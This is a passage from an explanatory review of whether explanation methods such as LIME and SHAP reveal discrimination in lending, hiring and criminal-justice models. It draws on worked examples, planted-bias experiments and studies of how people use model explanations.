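- The gap arises outside the decision process, for instance because one group went to schools with fewer resources.

Investigators can change one fact about an applicant and run the stored model again to see whether the result changes. They can also see what the developers trained the model to predict. If a firm trained its hiring model to find the salespeople with the highest revenues, investigators can ask whether revenue was a reasonable choice.

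The group-gap formula attributes 6 points of the loan model's gap to the ZIP code feature, but it does not show why default rates differ between the two neighbourhoods or whether the lender should have used those rates.

The proposal's weak point is its reliance on records that organisations may not keep. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn that, without safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect. Kroll and colleagues describe systems that update their rules after every decision, which would make storage demanding because an organisation would have to keep each version.

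Discrimination can also be deliberate. Kroll and colleagues describe "masking", in which a prejudiced developer purposely skews the training data or picks proxies so that the discrimination looks accidental. With good records, investigators could see which features the developer picked, but they might still have to guess why.

### Clear rules that lack a justification

Investigators with the weights, the records and a full breakdown of the gap would know that "please" contributes 0.078, but not whether a spam filter should count the word against a sender.

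Selbst and Barocas argue that goals such as preventing discrimination require explanations, but that the law also needs a way to judge whether the basis for a decision is acceptable. They find that the main American credit laws and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation deal almost entirely with making rules understandable. A lender could comply with these laws and tell an applicant exactly which rule it had applied, and the applicant might still not know whether the rule was a good one.

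This matters most for indirect discrimination, where a lender may have to show that a neutral rule is necessary. A weight shows that a feature helped predict the outcome in the training data, but not that the lender needed that feature.

People can test to some extent whether a model needs a pattern, even when they don't understand it. A developer could retrain the filter without "please" and count how much more spam gets through. If hardly any more does, there is little reason to keep the word. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that the case against using a proxy is clearer when other inputs would work equally well and do less harm to the protected group.

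This test is a good reply to Selbst and Barocas because it replaces intuition with measurement. But if the retrained filter lets through noticeably more spam, someone has to decide how much more is acceptable for a smaller gap. The development records that Selbst and Barocas want could show whether anybody ran the test, though the developers would be writing the evidence used to judge them.

### Replacing models that people cannot read

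The spam filter's breakdown by feature is exact because the filter is linear. When a model is too complex to read, people often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. Rudin argues that people should use an interpretable model instead for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin first argues that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful. An explanation that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary, and one that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well while citing features the model never uses. Her example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the datasets she has used, so a post-hoc explanation could attribute a prediction of rearrest to the person being Black, even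 though the model doesn't use race.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability always trade off. She finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and improve their predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

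Rudin proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that this rule would put the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Rudin's weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

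On discrimination, she claims that possible bias can be much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model. The spam filter supports this only when an examiner also has data on the senders. The examiner can then use a readable model to trace exactly where the gap comes from. An examiner who lacks those data sees a weight of almost zero on "Nigeria" and may stop looking.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations but argue that choosing an interpretable model, in medicine and elsewhere, may mean accepting a less accurate one. They think policymakers should face that trade-off openly. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features, the kind used in much of lending and criminal justice. She acknowledges that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but she had not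 come across one.

### The cost of simplicity

A different objection is that simplifying a model can itself harm a disadvantaged group. One of Rudin's methods for building a simple model searches for the rules that minimise this quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each added rule. If it is 0.01, the search adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the cases, and an extra rule would correct 10% of the decisions about its members without changing any others. This would lower the overall error rate by only half a percentage point, so the search would leave the rule out.

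In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove two general results about simplification. In their model, a simple rule sorts people into cells by some of their features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the same score, the cell's average. Short decision trees work this way, as do models that use only a few yes-or-no features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that a person's true performance depends on their features and not on their group, and that features associated with better performance are relatively more common in the advantaged group.

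Their example is a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 advantaged and 100 disadvantaged people apply, all with equally good grades. Sixty of the advantaged applicants and 20 of the disadvantaged ones have strong essays. In either group, applicants with strong essays will score 90 on some measure of later performance, and those with weak essays will score 70. If the college ignores the essays, it has to predict the same score for everyone, the average of 78.

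Now suppose the college has 20 places and fills them by lottery. On average, half of the places go to disadvantaged applicants, and the expected performance is 78. If the college instead admitted the 20 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, average performance would rise to 90 and all the places would go to the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such an improvement always exists. For any simple rule, a more complex one does at least as well on average performance and on the disadvantaged group's share at every admission rate, and does better on both at some rate.

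Their second result is that simplifying a model can create a reason to discriminate that did not exist before. A college that reads the essays gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If it ignores the essays, knowing the group lets it predict that advantaged applicants will average 82 and disadvantaged ones 74, so a college interested only in performance would prefer the advantaged group.

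Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in Agan and Starr's field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks to job applicants increased after localities adopted the laws. One interpretation is that employers who couldn't see the records relied more on race. If so, removing a feature that seems unfair can make outcomes worse for the group the removal was supposed to help.

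The first result gives Rudin her best reply, because the better rule may have to use group membership. If the college read all the essays and chose 20 of the 80 strong writers by lottery, average performance would rise, but the college would expect to admit only 5 disadvantaged applicants, compared with 10 if it ignored the essays. To raise both average performance and the group's share, the college has to favour disadvantaged applicants explicitly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this by noting that some kinds of disadvantage, such as where someone lives, are lawful to consider. But a college or lender that favoured applicants by race or sex could face a claim of direct discrimination.

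The theorem also does not establish how large the improvement is. Where Rudin is right that a simple model predicts about as well as a complex one, the improvement may be small. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that merging people into cells is only one way to make a model interpretable. A linear model that keeps every feature can be readable without discarding information in this way. They also accept that interpretable models may promote fairness by being easier to audit.

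### Seven claims about explanations

Many researchers have made broader claims for explanations than Rudin's critics or supporters would accept. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) sorts the claims made in 175 papers into seven types. Explainable AI here covers any method that makes a system's workings clearer, including interpretable models. The reviewers narrowed 1,003 records found by September 2022 to 122 papers, then added others by following citations.

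| Claim about explainable AI | Main objection in the review |
|---|---|
| It helps achieve fairness in general. | Ideas of fairness conflict, and the claim does not specify one. |
| It lets people report whether a model is fair. | Low importance of a protected attribute does not establish equal outcomes. |
| It lets people find the sources of unfairness. | The methods rely on unstated assumptions about what counts as unfair. |
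| It lets people reduce unfairness. | Removing patterns specific to a group can make bias worse. |
| It helps people judge whether a system is fair. | Organisations can present misleading explanations. |
| It makes people see a system as fairer. | People who come to understand a bias may see the system as less fair. |
| It lets people apply their own ideas of fairness. | Misleading explanations may cause people to accept bad advice or reject good advice. |

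Deck and colleagues found that claims about explanations and fairness were often vague, lacked a moral argument for the kind of fairness they assumed, or went beyond what the methods could do. Some papers treated explanations as a precondition for fairness, but Deck and colleagues argue that one can compare classification rates across groups without any explanation. Others treated explanations as a guarantee of fairness, but people can understand a model and still consider it unfair.

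The most direct mathematical error some researchers made was to treat a low importance score for a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity (equal approval rates across groups). Deck and colleagues explain that a low score doesn't guarantee fairness between groups, because other features can carry the same information, as "dollar" and "please" do in the invented email data. Nor does fairness require a low score, since a model may have to use the attribute to offset differences between the groups, as the college did when it corrected for biased letters.

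Attempts to correct discrimination can make the same error. Several papers proposed using an explanation method to find a protected attribute that influences the model and then dropping it. But other features may still carry the same information, and the dropped attribute may have been improving the model. Deck and colleagues give the example of hate speech detection. Abusive language differs by target group, so a model that accounts for the target can be more accurate and fairer. If developers stop the model from using those differences, it may rely on the patterns that work best for the majority.

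The review assesses the arguments in these papers, not how well explanations work in practice. Deck and colleagues ask researchers who make such claims to state which method they mean, what kind of fairness it is supposed to serve, how it would do so, and who would benefit.

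## Tests of explanation methods on models with known bias

Researchers can test whether a post-hoc explanation method exposes discrimination by deliberately building a bias into a model and checking whether the method reveals it. Unlike an auditor of a real lender, they already know the bias is there. Many of these experiments plant something simpler than racial bias, such as a mark on an X-ray. The mark still works much like a proxy, because the model relies on it when it should not, while its accuracy looks good.

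LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, give each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered a particular prediction.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a single decision by fitting a simple model around it. For an email that a filter has classified as spam, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of copies of the email, each with some of its words deleted at random.
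2. Run the filter on every copy and record the results.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few words, such as ten.

LIME explains a model's output for a single case by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's behavior near that case. The weights of the fitted model are the explanation. LIME does not use the original model's weights, so it works on any model that an examiner can run. To test it, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers that used at most ten features in any one case, so they knew which features counted. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. They acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

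### SHAP and the loan model

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the features. It starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed. The order can affect how much credit a feature gets, so SHAP averages the credit over every possible order. The method borrows from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

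In a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference, and the calculation reduces to a formula that *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves:

credit = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

In this hypothetical example, the applicant who scored 49 in the small loan model belongs to group B. The two groups are the same size, credit records do not vary with race or address, and the dataset has a column for race, which the model ignores. The averages for missed payments and credit history are invented.

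| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 15 | 1 | 0.6 | +6 |
| Years of credit history | −2 | 4 | 6 | +4 |
| ZIP code's default rate | 1 | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Race | 0 | Group B | n/a | 0 |

The average score is 34, and this applicant's credits add 15, for a score of 49. Race gets no credit for any applicant. The ZIP code's credit averages +3 in group B and −3 in group A, which accounts for the whole 6-point gap between the groups. An examiner will see this only by averaging the ZIP code's credit separately by race.

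However, race and ZIP code are not independent in this town. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP allows for such links, with independence as an optional simplifying assumption. Without that assumption, if race comes first, learning that the applicant is in group B raises the expected default rate of her ZIP code from 7% to 10%, so race gets 3 points and her actual ZIP code adds the other 2. If the ZIP code comes first, it gets all 5 points and race gets none. Averaging the two orders gives race 1.5 points and the ZIP code 3.5. Race therefore gets either zero or 1.5 points for the same decision by a model that does not use race, depending on which version of SHAP the examiner runs. Both figures are calculated correctly.

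The same pattern appears in real data. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that trained a neural network on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Race had a SHAP importance of 0.010, yet one racial group received the favourable prediction at 0.564 times the rate of another, below the four-fifths (0.8) mark.

Other methods that focus on the protected attribute have the same limitation. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that looks for decisions that would change if only a sensitive feature changed, and treats them as initial evidence of discrimination. The paper acknowledges that this approach leaves out proxies and indirect discrimination. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead examines how all the features relate to the protected attribute. Sharma measures how well each feature can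 act as a proxy, then alters the feature to make it a weaker one instead of dropping it or leaving it unchanged.

### Faults that explanations exposed

Explanations have helped people find and repair faulty models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in internet newsgroups. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

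The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues trained another version after removing many of the misleading features. It scored lower on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore have meant picking the worse model. People recruited online who were not machine-learning experts were good at picking the better one from explanations.

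Another group of online workers repaired the faulty classifier by reading explanations of ten posts at a time and marking words that it should not use. The researchers then retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions on ten other photographs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

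In both experiments, people could recognise the fault once they saw it, because they already knew that snow does not distinguish a wolf from a dog. It is harder to judge whether a model is at fault for using a ZIP code's default rate, since a lender can give a business reason for using it.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, a 2025 study of bias against groups of people, tested explanation methods on language models that detect hate speech. It scored each method by how well its explanations tracked unfair predictions. The best methods did well across several types of bias. Occlusion, which hides part of the text and measures how much the prediction changes, was among the best for the model BERT, while methods based on the model's gradients (how sensitive its output is to small changes in the input) worked better for Qwen3-4B. A method's faithfulness to the model did not determine how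 well it detected bias, so an auditor cannot choose a method by its general reputation for accuracy.

### Signals that nobody suspected

The students looking for snow had a clue, because the photographs included a husky in snow that the classifier had called a wolf. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods when the examiner does not know what to look for.

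They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty. To check whether a model had learned the signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of the images switched to the planted class, they counted the model as defective. If fewer than 10% switched, they treated it as normal.

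The researchers then tested four methods that produce a heat map of the pixels behind a prediction. They scored the similarity between pairs of maps, treating scores above 0.75 as high and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. When the hand X-ray carried the tag, the defective model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. An examiner who suspected the tag could therefore have used the maps to confirm the problem.

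An examiner who had only untagged X-rays would have had much less evidence of the defect. With guided backpropagation, the defective and normal models' maps of these images had a similarity of 0.75, so the defect barely showed. With the other three methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, so the maps did differ. But in practice an examiner rarely has a normal copy of the model for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a missing tag.

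The methods also produced false positives. On tagged images, the maps for the normal models, which did not rely on the tag, still scored between 0.41 and 0.81 against the ideal map, depending on the method and dataset. All four methods did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a defective model was 4. With explanations but no warning about planted signals, it was 3, so the explanations made participants more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only one method lowered the median to 2. The method measures how much a model relies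 on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, so it helps only people who already have a suspicion.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals after all, and proposed a way to compare different types of method on that task. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and did not test LIME or SHAP, but their result is still a reason to doubt that an auditor can find an unsuspected proxy by running an explanation tool on a sample of loan files.

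### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation that is accurate on average may be poor for a particular group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this using four datasets on income, passing the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network and a simpler model on each dataset, then explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two methods that build a readable copy of the whole model. They measured fidelity, the share of people for whom the explanation and the model give the same prediction.

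The largest gap was in the bar exam data, where LIME's fidelity to the neural network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than the average for everyone. The equivalent gap by sex in the income data was 6.9 points. The gap was under 1 point in the intensive care and reoffending data, so the problem depends heavily on the data and the model. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

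SHAP had no gap when it used all the model's features, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer, as people often do to keep explanations short. The absence of a gap with all features proves little, because SHAP's credits always add up to the model's output. In the loan example, they added up to 49 whether race received zero or 1.5 points.

An explanation can hide discrimination if it matches the model less closely for one group than for another. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. A simpler copy of it makes the same decisions for group A, but also approves 10 people in group B whom the model refused. The copy matches 95% of the model's decisions, yet it shows a gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the copy misstates this gap by exactly the difference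 between its average errors for the two groups.

The researchers tried several remedies. A more robust way of fitting LIME reduced the gaps in three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network, but training the readable copies on equal numbers of examples from each group did not help consistently. Making the underlying model fairer worked better in the bar exam data. When the researchers cut the racial gap in its predictions from 14 to 9 percentage points, the average difference in fidelity between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 for one type of explanation.

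Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on explanations, and estimated that unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. They took their assumptions about how people use explanations from studies of a different task, so the figure is only an illustration.

Later work found similar inequality in explanations of language models. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to five language models. Some tests used pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words such as "he" and "she". All six methods could produce explanations that differed significantly by gender in how faithful, stable or simple they were. The differences persisted when the researchers trained the models only on unbiased data, so they mainly blamed the explanation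 methods. Correcting the training data would therefore not be enough to make the explanations equally reliable.

### Methods that disagree

Auditors who do not trust one explanation might try several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which one explanation showed bankruptcy as a factor for the refusal and another showed it as a factor against.

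The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One, COMPAS, holds records of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. The researchers measured agreement in several ways. For example, one method might rank a loan's top three features as ZIP code, missed payments and income, while another ranks them as missed payments, ZIP code and income. The methods agree completely on the top three features, but only income has the same rank in both lists, so their rank agreement is one third.

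For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods agreed better on which five features were most important, but the data had only seven features, so two lists of five chosen at random would share 71% of their entries on average. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words.

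Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being faulty, since they can answer different questions, as the two versions of SHAP did in the loan example. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This spares users some confusion, but it does not prove the explanations right, since several methods could still agree on one that leaves out a proxy.

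Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that part of the problem has no technical fix. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information about default. Training can then produce two equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other on the debt ratio. A ranking of features that is faithful to each model must put income first for one and the debt ratio first for the other, so it cannot also stay the same after retraining unless it is allowed to declare a tie.

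Caraker and colleagues found that, in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining a model with a different random starting point could change which features SHAP ranked as more important. They conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. This is a serious limitation because lenders' data may contain overlapping proxies, such as ZIP code and occupation, and auditors using SHAP could identify either one as the main cause.

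They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated. This reduces reversals in the ranking to below 1%. However, an auditor would need the training data and enough access to retrain the model. The average also describes a family of similar models, whereas an applicant refused a loan needs to know what the lender's actual model did.

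### From planted signals to real audits

Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, claim that explanation methods can be used to ensure fairness. The experiments support the more limited claim that these methods can help people find a fault when it is visible and they know what kind of fault to look for. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reviewed more than 300 publications and concluded that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups. Observing a model's behaviour is not enough to establish this without further assumptions about cause and effect. People can also deliberately make an explanation look fairer than the model it describes.

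Explanation tools often lack functions that an auditor of discrimination would need. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) tested four tools, including LIME, on models trained on COMPAS. All four could identify influential features, and the weights of a simple model showed that being African American was among the strongest influences towards a "high risk" label. But none had a function for examining the effect of attributes the user had marked as sensitive, and only one compared accuracy across groups. Alikhademi and colleagues warn that users could easily overlook proxies.

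Real discrimination is also harder to recognise than a planted signal. Adebayo and colleagues used signals strong enough to change most of a model's predictions, and a hospital tag is clearly not evidence of a child's age. A ZIP code's effect may be weaker and spread over several related features, and a lender could defend using it if it also helps to predict default. Planted-bias tests therefore measure how reliably a method reveals a fault whose nature and strength the researchers already know, not how often an auditor using LIME or SHAP would find discrimination in a model that a lender actually uses, where nobody knows the faults in advance.

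## Experiments with people who are shown a model's reasons

An accurate explanation of a biased model helps only if the reader recognises the bias and acts to correct it. Researchers have tested this by giving people a biased model's predictions, with or without the reasons behind them. Some experiments measured only whether people thought the model was unfair. Others also measured whether people's own decisions became fairer, and people who noticed a bias often failed to correct it.

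### Judging whether a model is fair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The model was trained on COMPAS records and used race as a feature. Some participants saw a version in which being African American raised the predicted risk. Others saw a version trained on data the researchers had altered to reduce this effect, which cut the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. The two versions were about equally accurate, at 67.1% and 67.6%.

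Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- Influence: how strongly each feature counts in the model.
- Demographic: for each of the defendant's characteristics, the share of people with that characteristic in the training data who had the predicted outcome.
- Sensitivity: which changes to the defendant's features would have reversed the prediction.
- Case-based: how many people with the same features in the training data had the predicted outcome.

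Participants judged six defendants and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly. The researchers chose two of the six from cases where changing the defendant's race alone would have reversed the original model's prediction. They call this disparate impact, although a lawyer would more likely call it disparate treatment. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the original model as less fair than the corrected one.

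Sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern a single defendant, exposed the difference between the two kinds of case better than general descriptions of the model did. Participants could read in a sensitivity explanation that a man called Nolan would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white. But this lowered their fairness ratings only if they already objected to using race. About a third of participants thought that using race was fair or had no view either way, and they did not rate the original model less fair than the corrected one. People who trusted machine learning became more confident that the model was fair when they read a general description of it.

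The researchers deliberately showed participants many cases in which the bias was visible. Race decided the prediction in only 23 of about 1,000 test cases, all very close to the model's threshold. Someone who read six explanations picked at random would have had about a one-in-eight chance of seeing even one of these cases.

Dodge and colleagues measured only participants' opinions of the software. Participants made their own prediction about each defendant before seeing the model's, so the experiment does not show whether explanations made their decisions fairer.

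### Loan decisions with a biased model

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured both opinions and decisions. They analysed answers from 350 people, recruited online in the United States, who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The profiles came from about 14,000 real loans on the lending website Prosper. The researchers gave each borrower an invented gender so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time.

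They then trained two kinds of model on these data. One used gender as a feature, so its bias was direct. The other instead used the applicant's university, which was also invented. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so this feature worked as a proxy for gender.

Participants judged ten applicants, received some information about the model's bias, and then judged ten more. Each profile showed the model's prediction, five features from the real loan, such as its size and the borrower's occupation, and either the applicant's gender or their university. In each set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The women's acceptance rate was therefore 0.67 times the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule.

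Some participants also saw a bar chart of how far each listed feature pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late". The bars came directly from the model's weights, so if people failed to spot the bias, an inaccurate approximation like those LIME sometimes produces could not be the cause.

After the first ten applicants, everyone learned about the four-fifths rule and the model's acceptance rates, which were 60% for men and 40% for women. Some participants who had seen universities also received a list showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others got only a general warning that models can use proxies, such as ZIP code for race.

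The table gives the main effects. The fairness rating is participants' agreement that the model was fair across genders. Parity is women's acceptance rate divided by men's in the participants' own decisions, so a fall means women did worse relative to men. Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| What changed | Model's bias came from | Fairness rating | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
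| Explanations added | Gender | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| Explanations added | University | +0.11 (n.s.) | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | Gender | −0.29 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| Bias and college list disclosed, no explanations | University | −0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | Gender | −0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | University | −0.43 | +0.10 |
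| Bias and college list disclosed, with explanations | University | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | Gender | −1.01 | +0.01 (n.s.) |
| Explanations, bias disclosure and college list, compared with none of them | University | −0.46 | +0.03 (n.s.) |

Explanations exposed the direct bias. People who saw the bar for gender rated the model as much less fair, and were 33 percentage points more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. Yet their acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points, or about two fewer women for every three participants, while their rate for men did not change significantly.

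When the bias came through the university, explanations did not significantly change how fair the model seemed to people, but they did lower the women's acceptance rate by 7 points.

Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Without explanations, people judged colleges by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With explanations, some treated women's colleges as the model did. One wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them. They cite an earlier experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations also led people to make less fair decisions. The effect lasted after participants stopped seeing the model's predictions.

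When the bias came through the university, telling people about it helped if they could also see the explanations. Parity rose by 0.10 when they learned only the acceptance rates, and by 0.16 when they also got the college list. One participant without the list thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

Most of this improvement only reversed the harm the explanations had done. People who had both explanations and disclosure were more likely to see the model as unfair than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. A few still trusted the model after learning about its bias, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who had trusted AI more before the experiment were less likely to recognise the indirect bias.

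The estimated effects of disclosure are less certain than those of explanations. Every participant learned about the bias before seeing the second set of applicants, so the effect of disclosure can't be separated from the effect of practice. However, the groups without explanations had the same practice, and their parity did not change significantly.

In the invented data, women repaid on time less often than men, so following the model's bias could make a participant more accurate. Explanations raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the gender model and 2 for the university model, but they also widened the gap in acceptance rates. Someone who cared about equal error rates instead of equal acceptance rates might judge the same decisions differently.

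### More overrides, but not better ones

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) kept a model's recommendations the same and changed only the reasons people saw for them. They asked 600 lay people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus of 5 pence for each correct answer. The model got eight right but, in line with gender stereotypes, mislabelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

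One group saw no explanations. Two other groups saw the biographies with the most influential words highlighted by LIME. One group's highlights came from a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other's came from a model that used words associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The researchers picked biographies on which both models made the same prediction.

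People who saw job-related words highlighted rated the model's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 among people who saw gendered words highlighted. Both groups had received the same recommendations, with the same errors about women, so the job-related words gave false reassurance.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary published by the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that people who saw gendered words were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model than people who saw job-related words. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences were not statistically significant. Participants who thought the model was least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it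 was fairest, and they rejected more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

The extra overrides still narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers and 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 9.7 points because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap.

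The gendered highlights made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates. But Schoeffer and colleagues stress that the highlights did this by shifting errors between groups, not by making participants better at spotting the model's mistakes. The same suspicion could do harm if a model used gender to correct for biased data, as the college's formula used race to correct for unfair letters. People who overrode that model whenever they saw it use gender would bring back the original bias.

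This result seems to conflict with the loan experiment, in which people who saw gender in an explanation agreed more with the biased predictions. The experiments' designs may explain the difference. The loan charts showed gender next to ordinary financial features, so a participant could justify accepting a biased prediction by the size of the loan. The gendered model in the biography experiment used only words associated with gender, so its highlights gave people little else to rely on.

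### Showing people a measurement of the bias

An explanation can show how unequally a model treats two groups, rather than how it reaches its predictions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 lay people in the United States who decided whether to grant parole. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was towards an ethnic group and which features contributed to the bias. The researchers generated the charts at random and balanced the recommendations across groups, so the experiment tested how people react to a warning of bias that did not come from a real model.

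A false positive here means that a participant denied parole to someone who would not have reoffended. The gap between Black and white candidates' false positive rates was 39.6 percentage points when participants decided alone and 17.0 points when they saw the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

However, participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Each person's false positive rate for each race was based on only two candidates when they decided alone, and on eight when they had the charts. The last column below shows the average gap for someone who decided every case by flipping a coin, and so had no racial bias.

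| Condition | Decisions per person | Observed gap (points) | Gap from coin flips (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 39.6 | 37.5 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 19.8 | 27.3 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 17.0 | 19.6 |

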